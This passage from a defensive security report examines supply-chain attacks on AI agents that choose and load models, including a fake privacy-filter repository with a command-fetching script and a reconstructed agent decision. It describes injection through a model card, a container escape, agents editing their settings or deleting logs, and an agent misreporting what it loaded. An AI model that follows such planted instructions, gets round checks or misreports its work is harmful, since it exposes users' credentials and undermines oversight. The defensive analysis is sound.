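According to Tencent, another company found a flaw in March that let people manipulate ClawHub's rankings. Bought or faked popularity is therefore a risk for skills as well as models.

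### Lock files

A lock file records the exact version of every package that a project uses, usually with a hash of each one. Later installations fetch those versions even if newer ones exist. Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* (2025) reports that attackers took over 18 npm packages with a combined 2.6 billion weekly downloads on September 8, 2025. The developer blog post *Post-Mortem*, by sathishcodes, reports that projects with lock files weren't directly affected unless they updated during the attack, which lasted about two and a half hours.

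One blog post is weak evidence, but the result follows from how lock files work. Pinning a model's revision gives the same protection. Models are also easier to pin, because a model typically depends on few other repositories, while a JavaScript project may depend on hundreds of packages.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period means refusing any release until it has been public for a set time. GitHub, which runs npm, says that since July 2026 its package update tool, Dependabot, has by default waited three days before proposing a new version. Security fixes are exempt. Datadog Security Labs recommended a waiting period after the axios attack, and Microsoft recommended one after the August worm.

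GitHub's announcement shows that the feature exists, not how many infections it has prevented. The best evidence is how quickly people caught past attacks:

| Attack | Time until detection or removal | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Lightning, 2026 | 42 minutes | Yes |
| Bitwarden's command-line tool, 2026 | 90 minutes | Yes |
| 18 npm packages, September 2025 | About 2.5 hours | Yes |
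| Axios, 2026 | Just under 3 hours | Yes |
| Second Shai-Hulud worm, 2025 | One to three days from the first uploads | Probably, but narrowly for the earliest |
| xz, 2024 | 34 days | No |
| Eight npm packages, reported 2026 | Up to three years | No |

Waiting before installing a package works best for popular packages, because security companies and many users watch them closely. Someone who waits three days to install an obscure package may learn nothing, since nobody else may have looked at it.

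This is a serious limit for models. The fake Qwen and DeepSeek repositories had been online for about two weeks before HiddenLayer traced them, so a three-day wait would not have helped. A French classifier with 40 downloads could go unexamined for months. If the harm is in the weights, there may be no visible sign of it.

Waiting to adopt a new version is less of a problem for models than for software packages, because a classifier rarely needs an urgent update. A firm could easily wait two weeks. It should count from the date of the revision, not the date the repository was created, because one malicious GGUF publisher uploaded clean templates and replaced them days later.

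### Two-factor login

Several of these attacks got around two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password. The September 2025 takeover began with a fake email about resetting two-factor login, according to Datadog. In the axios case, the attackers controlled the maintainer's computer. Automated systems may also publish with access tokens that skip the second step, and the August worm looked for these tokens.

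GitHub has added two protections since the axios attack. One makes important npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. The axios attackers changed the account's email address, so this rule might have delayed them, though they could have published without changing it. The other protection, staged publishing, is opt-in and holds each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor.

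Both ideas would work as well for model accounts as for package accounts, and staged publishing might work better because model publishers release less often. But they protect only honest publishers, since someone who opens an account to distribute malware can approve their own uploads.

### Publishing tied to a verified build

Under trusted publishing, an approved build system uploads the package, so there is no long-lived password or token for attackers to steal. The system can also attach provenance, a signed record of the source code and build process that produced the package. Users can check this record to confirm that the package came from the project's own build.

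Malicious packages can pass this check, as the attack on TanStack, a set of popular web development libraries, showed. On May 11, 2026, attackers got into TanStack's release process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malicious versions had valid provenance because TanStack's real build system had produced them. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. An outside researcher reported the attack after about 20 minutes, according to devtake. TanStack had no alert of its own for unexpected releases.

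Three weeks later, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 packages, according to Unit 42. This is probably the June incident described in the Databricks study, in which attackers republished everything in one company's namespace through trusted publishing.

Provenance still has some value. Endor Labs found that in its later spread, the August worm typically used stolen tokens to publish versions without provenance. A user who required provenance from packages that normally have it would have rejected those versions. Microsoft also found that many malicious versions matched no change in the public source code, which a program can also check.

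Little of the benefit that provenance brings to software packages carries over to models. People can read the source code that a package's provenance points to and, for some software, rebuild the package. A model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training data and training script, which publishers often keep private. Even with both, anyone who retrains the model will rarely get identical weights and may spend millions of dollars. A signed provenance record could still show which company's system trained a model and on which files, but not whether those files were poisoned.

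Conversion is the exception because a third party can often repeat the step from full weights to a quantised copy, as Liu and Tsai's experiments showed. Verified builds would therefore be most useful for this step.

### Blocking code that runs on installation

Many npm attacks used install scripts, which run automatically when a package is installed. In the Databricks study, attackers had added or changed such scripts in 78% of the compromised versions, compared with 4% of the packages that attackers created themselves. Version 12 of npm doesn't run these scripts unless the user approves them. This should stop many attacks that use compromised versions from starting automatically, but the malicious code can still run when a program uses the package.

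A package's install script runs before anyone has used the package, even earlier than the code in a pickle file, which runs when someone loads it. This counts against The Next Web's argument that running code on loading makes models inherently more dangerous than packages. Models also have a better remedy, because most work well as safetensors files with custom code refused, while a package has to run code to be useful.

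### Quick removal

According to GitHub, more than 30,000 packages appear on npm every day, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. GitHub scans every version, and a person confirms each detection before the company acts. Without that review, even a 1% false alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

Removing a malicious package from a registry limits new victims but does not help people who have already installed it. Copies also remain in local caches and company download servers, so Microsoft advises clearing them after an attack.

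Once someone reports a malicious model, Hugging Face can remove it as quickly as package registries remove malicious packages, as it did with the fake Llama model. But malicious models are harder to find. A package is mostly text, so a reviewer can compare a new version with the last one line by line. A model may take up 15 gigabytes, and further training can change almost every number in it. Scanners can read a model's templates, code and file headers, but they can't read its weights in the same way.

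Removing a model may also leave more behind, because other people make quantised copies, adapters and further fine-tunes of it, and these remain available. If these derivatives don't declare their base model, the registry has no simple way to find them or warn their users.

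## Deciding whether to load, with a worked case

Each check provides only part of the evidence needed to decide whether to load a model. The agent, or the software around it, still has to choose one of four options: load the model normally, load it only in confinement (on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing), ask a person, or refuse.

There is enough reason to refuse a model if its files don't match their recorded hashes, a scan has identified malware, or nobody can explain a script or an added block of instructions. If the model passes the file checks, the decision depends on who published it and what it will access or affect.

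| Publisher | Nothing sensitive | Private data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Load | Load in confinement and keep the network blocked afterwards | Load in confinement, then ask a person |
| Unknown | Load in confinement | Load in confinement, then ask a person | Refuse |

No standards body seems to have published a table like this, so the entries here are judgements, not tested thresholds. A publisher counts as known only if the agent has confirmed the account through the publisher's own website, or if the organisation has already checked and used that account's models.

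A model has access to the data it receives and to everything else the loading program can read, so even a toy model belongs in the credentials column if it loads in a session that holds a write token. Removing the token moves the model to a safer column, so a refusal in the bottom right cell often means only that the model shouldn't be loaded on that machine. A model also belongs in the credentials column if an agent with a shell will act on its output, even if the model runs on an isolated machine.

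The firm's emails contain customers' private data, and an individual published the French classifier, so a person should decide whether to load it. The decision is fairly easy, because the classifier only returns a label and can run without a network connection.

### Checks that software should enforce

Many of the checks have the same right answer for every model and need no judgement. Ordinary software should enforce these by refusing:

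- a request that doesn't include a full commit hash
- a repository whose malware scans have flagged a file or haven't finished
- weights in a format that can run code
- custom code, unless a reviewer has approved it at that revision
- files whose hashes differ from the recorded ones
- a new account or repository, until it reaches a minimum age or a person approves it

Agents do these things inconsistently. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, some agents ran a harmful program even though they could have read all its code. Agents also read the publisher's text, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by six national cyber security agencies, warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A program that compares two hashes avoids this risk because it doesn't read the model card.

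The agent must not be able to change the rules. If it can edit the settings file, it may do so to get past an error, just as it may change the custom-code setting in Transformers. A company download server is a better place for the rules. The software should also check every load against them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes attackers exploiting permissions that a system checks only at startup, and an approval for "this publisher" could become outdated in the same way. Approving a single revision instead of a publisher avoids this problem.

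The agent can still judge whether a model suits the task, what a difference between two templates does, and which questions a reviewer needs to answer.

### Confinement for a first load

A confined load has five steps:

1. Download the files on a separate machine without opening them, and record their hashes. Public models usually need no access token. If one does, use a token that can only read.
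2. Start a throwaway virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Don't copy in environment variables, browser profiles or keys.
3. Copy the files in and check their hashes. Block all outbound connections, and record every attempt to make one.
4. Load the model with custom code refused, run the labelled test emails, and record which programs start and which files they open.
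5. Save the log elsewhere and delete the machine.

A text classifier does not need to contact a website, look for saved passwords or start a command shell, so one unexplained attempt to do any of these is enough to reject it.

A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container because a container shares the core of the host's operating system. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a leader of the security nonprofit OWASP, gives the example of an attack on the agent Auto-GPT, which followed instructions on a web page and ran code that escaped from a badly configured container to the host.

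An uneventful first load is weak evidence that a model is safe. The malware behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for signs of a virtual machine, such as a small disk or little memory, according to HiddenLayer. It also ran only on Windows. On Linux, the script in the repository would have failed to start the malware and hidden the error, so a tester might have seen nothing wrong. But the script first had to fetch its command from a website, and a connection log should show that attempt on any system. Blocking the network without logging connections would have prevented the harm but left no record of the attempt.

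Confinement doesn't reveal a backdoor in the weights either, but it limits what the backdoor can do, especially if the restrictions stay in place. A model that reads private data on the firm's own server rarely needs the internet, so the firm can keep the network block permanently.

### An approved mirror or open access

An internal mirror is a company server that holds copies of approved models. An allow-list permits only certain publishers or revisions, but the company may still download them from the registry. A company can also filter what comes from the registry, as in Cloudsmith's example, and let through any model that meets automatic rules.

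| | Open access | Automatic filter | Approved mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | More than 3 million models | Models that meet the rules | Models that somebody has reviewed |
| Delay for a new model | None | Minutes, or days with a minimum age | Until a reviewer is free |
| Look-alike accounts | The agent has to notice them | Some get through | Get in only if a reviewer makes a mistake |
| Reused account names | New files arrive under the old name | Blocked if the rules require a recorded revision | No effect on stored copies |
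| Backdoored weights | Possible | Possible | Possible, but one test can serve every user |

No one seems to have measured how much delay a mirror adds. If each review takes half a day and a team's agents request five new models a week, reviews take half of one person's working time. Storage is a smaller problem, since 40 models of 15 gigabytes each need 600 gigabytes.

These drawbacks are small for the firm, which needs one classifier and perhaps one or two other models. They would be much larger for a research group that tries dozens of new models a week, and its members might bypass the mirror. Such a group could use the filter for experiments on isolated machines and require the mirror for anything that handles private data.

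A mirror also protects only the agents that have to use it. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports a survey in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents they didn't know about. Token Security commissioned the survey, so the figure deserves some caution, but it still suggests that companies should block direct downloads at the network rather than rely on each agent's settings.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

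Current guidance supports most of these measures but rarely covers an agent that chooses a model by itself. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) comes closest, listing agentic supply chain vulnerabilities as the fourth of ten main risks. Sotiropoulos includes models among the parts that may be poisoned, and advises against loading third-party models without "attestation or sandboxing", where attestation means a signed statement about where something came from.

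Velida's *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* goes through OWASP's controls for this risk, which include curated registries, allow-lists, pinning by content hash and commit, sandboxes with strict network limits, and repeated hash checks while the system runs. All of these would work for models. However, the examples for the control on look-alike names are PyPI, npm and two agent frameworks, and do not include a model registry.

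The same control calls for automatically rejecting anything "unsigned or unverified", which is too strict for Hugging Face, where signatures are often missing. The advice in Sotiropoulos's slides is more practical because it allows unsigned models to run in a sandbox.

The six-agency guide recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out two of the three columns in the decision table. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guide also recommends that organisations keep a registry of trusted third-party components and use only those. The US National Security Agency notes that the guide has a separate part on managing such components. The registry advice fits an approved mirror well, although a "component" can be any tool or package.

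The most specific advice on models comes from *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a supply chain guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies. It recommends validating models when retrieving them, choosing trusted sources and using weights-only formats, which it says rarely have significant downsides. It also warns about backdoors and about malware hidden in weights or metadata. The guide advises quarantining and testing outside material in the context of datasets, but the same procedure suits models.

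NIST, the US standards agency, is still drafting its guidance for agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) is a draft classification of attacks and defences, open for comment until December 18. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, so it doesn't set rules for loading models.

Those rules may come from a second project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) NIST plans separate lists of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. The only outline it has posted for the project covers predictive AI, such as the firm's classifier, not the agent that selects it.

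### Two privacy filters: a reconstruction

Suppose the firm asks its agent for a model that removes personal data from the emails before they're stored. It is May 7, 2026, and the agent finds both openai/privacy-filter and its imitation, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which Hugging Face hasn't yet removed. This case is a reconstruction from published facts about the two repositories, not a record of a real agent's session. Where those facts don't give a result, the table gives a likely one or marks it unknown.

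| Check | What it would have returned | Would it alone have stopped the agent from loading the imitation? |
|---|---|---|
| Trending rank, downloads and likes | The imitation in first place, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes | No, it would have favoured the imitation |
| Model card | Nearly identical text, plus an instruction in the imitation to run a script | Only if the agent had compared the cards and questioned the instruction |
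| Link from OpenAI's website | Probably openai/privacy-filter | Yes |
| Verified badge | Probably a badge for openai and none for Open-OSS | No, because honest publishers may have none |
| Creation date | Probably less than a day old, for a model released in April | Yes, if the software had enforced a minimum age |
| Pinned revision and file hashes | Valid hashes for both repositories | No, the agent would have pinned the malicious version |
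| Signature | Probably none for either | No, unless the firm rejected all unsigned models |
| File list | Two scripts in the imitation, loader.py and start.bat | Yes, if unexplained scripts lead to refusal |
| Registry's malware scan | Unknown | Unknown, though an unfinished scan would have delayed the load |
| Weight format and custom-code setting | Unknown for the imitation | No, because these settings don't apply to a script that the agent runs itself |
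| Reading the script | Code that fetches a command from a website and runs it in a hidden window | Probably, if the agent had read all of it carefully |
| Chat template | Probably none, because this kind of model doesn't need one | No |
| Behaviour tests | Unknown | No, because the script would have run before the tests |
| Confined first load | A recorded attempt to contact a website | No, but it would have prevented the theft and exposed the attempt |
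| Approved mirror | Neither model, unless somebody had reviewed it | Yes |

Any one of four checks would have been enough, and the agent could have made all four before opening any file. The first three take almost no effort. The fourth, the mirror, would also have blocked the genuine model until somebody reviewed it. The trending list, where the agent would probably have started, would have misled it.

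Reading the script is less reliable than it seems. According to HiddenLayer, the script began with decoy code that imitated a real model loader, and the harmful function's name suggested that it verified checksums. The harmful command was hosted on an outside website, so the attacker could replace it without changing any hash in the repository.

The agent should refuse the imitation and continue with the genuine model. The Hacker News (2026) confirms that OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 to find and remove personal information. The page for OpenAI's *privacy-filter* has a safetensors tag and lists the task as token classification, which means labelling words or parts of words. Because the publisher is known and the data is private, the firm should load the model in confinement and keep the network blocked.

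The firm still has to test the model on its own French emails. Even if the model finds all 300 personal details in a labelled sample, it may still miss up to about 1% of those in the other emails, by the earlier formula. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the stored emails.

The reconstruction benefits from hindsight. This imitation was new, had an unfamiliar account name and came with an obvious script. An attacker who put a backdoor in safetensors weights and waited a month would have passed the file list and age checks. The link from OpenAI's website would still have led to the right account, so following such a link is the most valuable quick check for models from well-known organisations.

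### How often a warning is right

Whether a scanner's warning is likely to be true depends on how common malicious models are among those it checks. Let b be the share of models that are malicious, s the share of malicious models that the scanner catches, and f the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. The share of warnings that are real is:

real warnings = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The Malspark scan found 5 malicious repositories among 3,273,389. A scanner that caught all 5 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 32,700 false alarms. Only about one in 6,500 of its warnings would identify a malicious repository.

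The scan probably missed some, but even with 50 malicious repositories, only about 0.15% of the warnings would be real.

Attackers try to put their models where agents and people will look first, so malicious models are more common there than across the whole site. The fake Privacy Filter was up for less than 18 hours. Suppose it was first in trending for all of that time, and no other malicious model reached first place that year. An agent that picked the top trending model at a random moment that year would then get a malicious one about once in 487 tries, compared with about once in 655,000 for a random repository.

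| What the agent is looking at | Share malicious | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| A random public repository | 5 in 3,273,389 | 0.015% |
| The top trending model at a random moment in the year | About 1 in 487 | 17% |
| The two Privacy Filter repositories on May 7 | 1 in 2 | 99% |

All three rows assume a scanner that misses nothing and wrongly flags 1%. The middle row depends on a single known case, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect's size. The same warning that a registry can't act on without further checks could be nearly conclusive for an agent choosing between two look-alikes.

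### PROVISO: an automatic decision before each action

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, built a program that automates this kind of decision. It runs after an agent proposes an action, such as installing a skill, but before the action happens. PROVISO separates trusted text, such as the user's request and the deployment's rules, from text that the agent read elsewhere. It then compares the proposed action with an alternative, which may be a refusal, and picks the one with the higher estimated value. In this paper, "provenance" means whether text came from the user or from outside, not who made a file.

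For a choice between installing and refusing, PROVISO estimates the probability that the package is unsafe and blocks it above a set threshold. The researchers tested this on 1,650 agent skills, of which 150 were malicious:

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed, out of 150 | Harmless skills wrongly blocked, out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| PROVISO | 26 (17.3%) | 15 (1.0%) |
| SkillGate | 55 (36.7%) | 19 (1.3%) |
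| Cisco, using a language model | 2 (1.3%) | 114 (7.6%) |
| Sentry, using a language model | 0 | 124 (8.3%) |

PROVISO has the best balance between the two kinds of error, but it may not be the best choice for every user. For an agent with many suitable candidates, the fact that Sentry missed no malicious skills may matter more than PROVISO's fewer false alarms.

About 89% of PROVISO's warnings in the test were correct, but 9% of the skills tested were malicious, far more than on a real registry. If 1.9% were malicious, the share that Snyk confirmed on ClawHub, about 62% of its warnings would be correct at the same error rates. Those error rates may also change. On three other sets of skills, PROVISO wrongly blocked between 0.7% and 9.7% of the harmless ones, and the researchers trained it separately for each set. They didn't test attacks designed to get past it.

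The trust labels, which mark where each piece of text came from, also contributed little to this result. Removing them lowered the F1 score from 85.8 to 85.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Training for the step of choosing which parts of a long package to examine mattered much more, as the score dropped to 69.1 without it.

In the skill tests, PROVISO had no user instruction describing the package, so it treated the skill's own stated purpose as trusted. That could help it detect a privacy filter that runs hidden commands, because the code contradicts the description. But it wouldn't reveal that somebody had copied the description from OpenAI. The tests covered skills made of text and code, so they provide no evidence about harmful weights.

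The approach is still useful for choosing models because it compares the proposed action with an alternative. Refusing a model is much less of a setback when the agent has already found a similar one from a known publisher. An agent could therefore prepare a second choice before it asks for permission to load the first.

### Asking a person

In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Approval works only if the person pays attention, and people who see too many harmless requests may start approving them by habit, a problem known as approval fatigue.

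Suppose a company's agents load 1,000 models a week. A person who had to approve every load would have about 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each in a 40-hour week. If the person reviewed only the models a scanner flagged, they would get about ten requests a week. But if the agents picked repositories at random, only one warning in about 6,500 would be real, and the reviewer could expect to wait more than 12 years for it. Real agents don't pick at random, so the wait should be shorter, but most requests would probably still be for harmless models.

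Only two of the decision table's six cells require a person to decide, which keeps requests rare. If the same question keeps coming up, the company should turn the answer into a rule that software enforces.

The wording of the request matters too. OWASP's list of risks includes people trusting an agent's confident explanation too readily. In an example that Sotiropoulos gives, an assistant reports that it has verified a supplier payment, but an attacker had planted false information in its memory. A finance worker then approves the fraudulent payment. A request to load a model should therefore come from the download software and contain facts the reviewer can check:

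- the full address and revision
- when the account and repository were created
- which checks failed or returned nothing
- what data and credentials the model could reach
- the best alternative the agent found

If nobody answers, the model should stay blocked.

According to Reed Smith, the six-agency guide also suggests having several agents agree before a risky action, along with human review. The agents' agreement is weak evidence if they make the same mistakes, as when all five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. It is better to have one agent propose a model and ordinary software verify its address.

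No published experiment seems to measure approval fatigue among people who review models. A company can test its own reviewers by occasionally adding a request they should refuse, such as one for a harmless copy of a model under a look-alike name. Even if the reviewers refuse 30 of these requests in a row, they may still miss up to about 10% of similar ones, so the test needs to continue for some time.

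### Auditing the process afterwards

Auditors need a record of each load. The record should include the original request, the search results in the order the agent saw them, the chosen revision, the file hashes, the scan results and the loader's settings. It should also include any blocked connections and the name of whoever approved an exception. The download and loading software should write this record, because an agent's summary can be wrong. In KDnuggets' test, ML Intern reported one dataset address and loaded another.

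The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete the log. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent with broad write access that deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider included that instruction in an otherwise normal request. Each agent also needs its own account. Otherwise, an attacker who misuses a trusted agent leaves entries that look legitimate, and nobody can tell which agent loaded the model.

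A reviewer can then do three things regularly:

1. Compare every recorded model with the registry, and look for repositories that Hugging Face has since disabled or publishers have withdrawn.
2. Choose a small random sample of loads and repeat all the checks by hand, including loads that raised no warning. This can reveal mistakes that the automatic rules miss.
3. Count the exceptions. If people often override a rule, either the rule is too strict or the approvals have become a habit.

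*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends testing and securing the monitors, keeping evidence, and verifying containment before agents resume work. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but these three practices also suit a firm whose agent has loaded a bad model.

If the firm had run the fake Privacy Filter on a Windows machine, it could use the log to identify which machine and which credentials were at risk. HiddenLayer advises isolating such a machine, reinstalling its operating system instead of trying to clean it, and not logging in to anything from it until it has been reinstalled. The firm would also have to replace every password, token and key stored on the machine, and end all open browser sessions, because a stolen session can let an attacker into an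 account without a password or a second login step.
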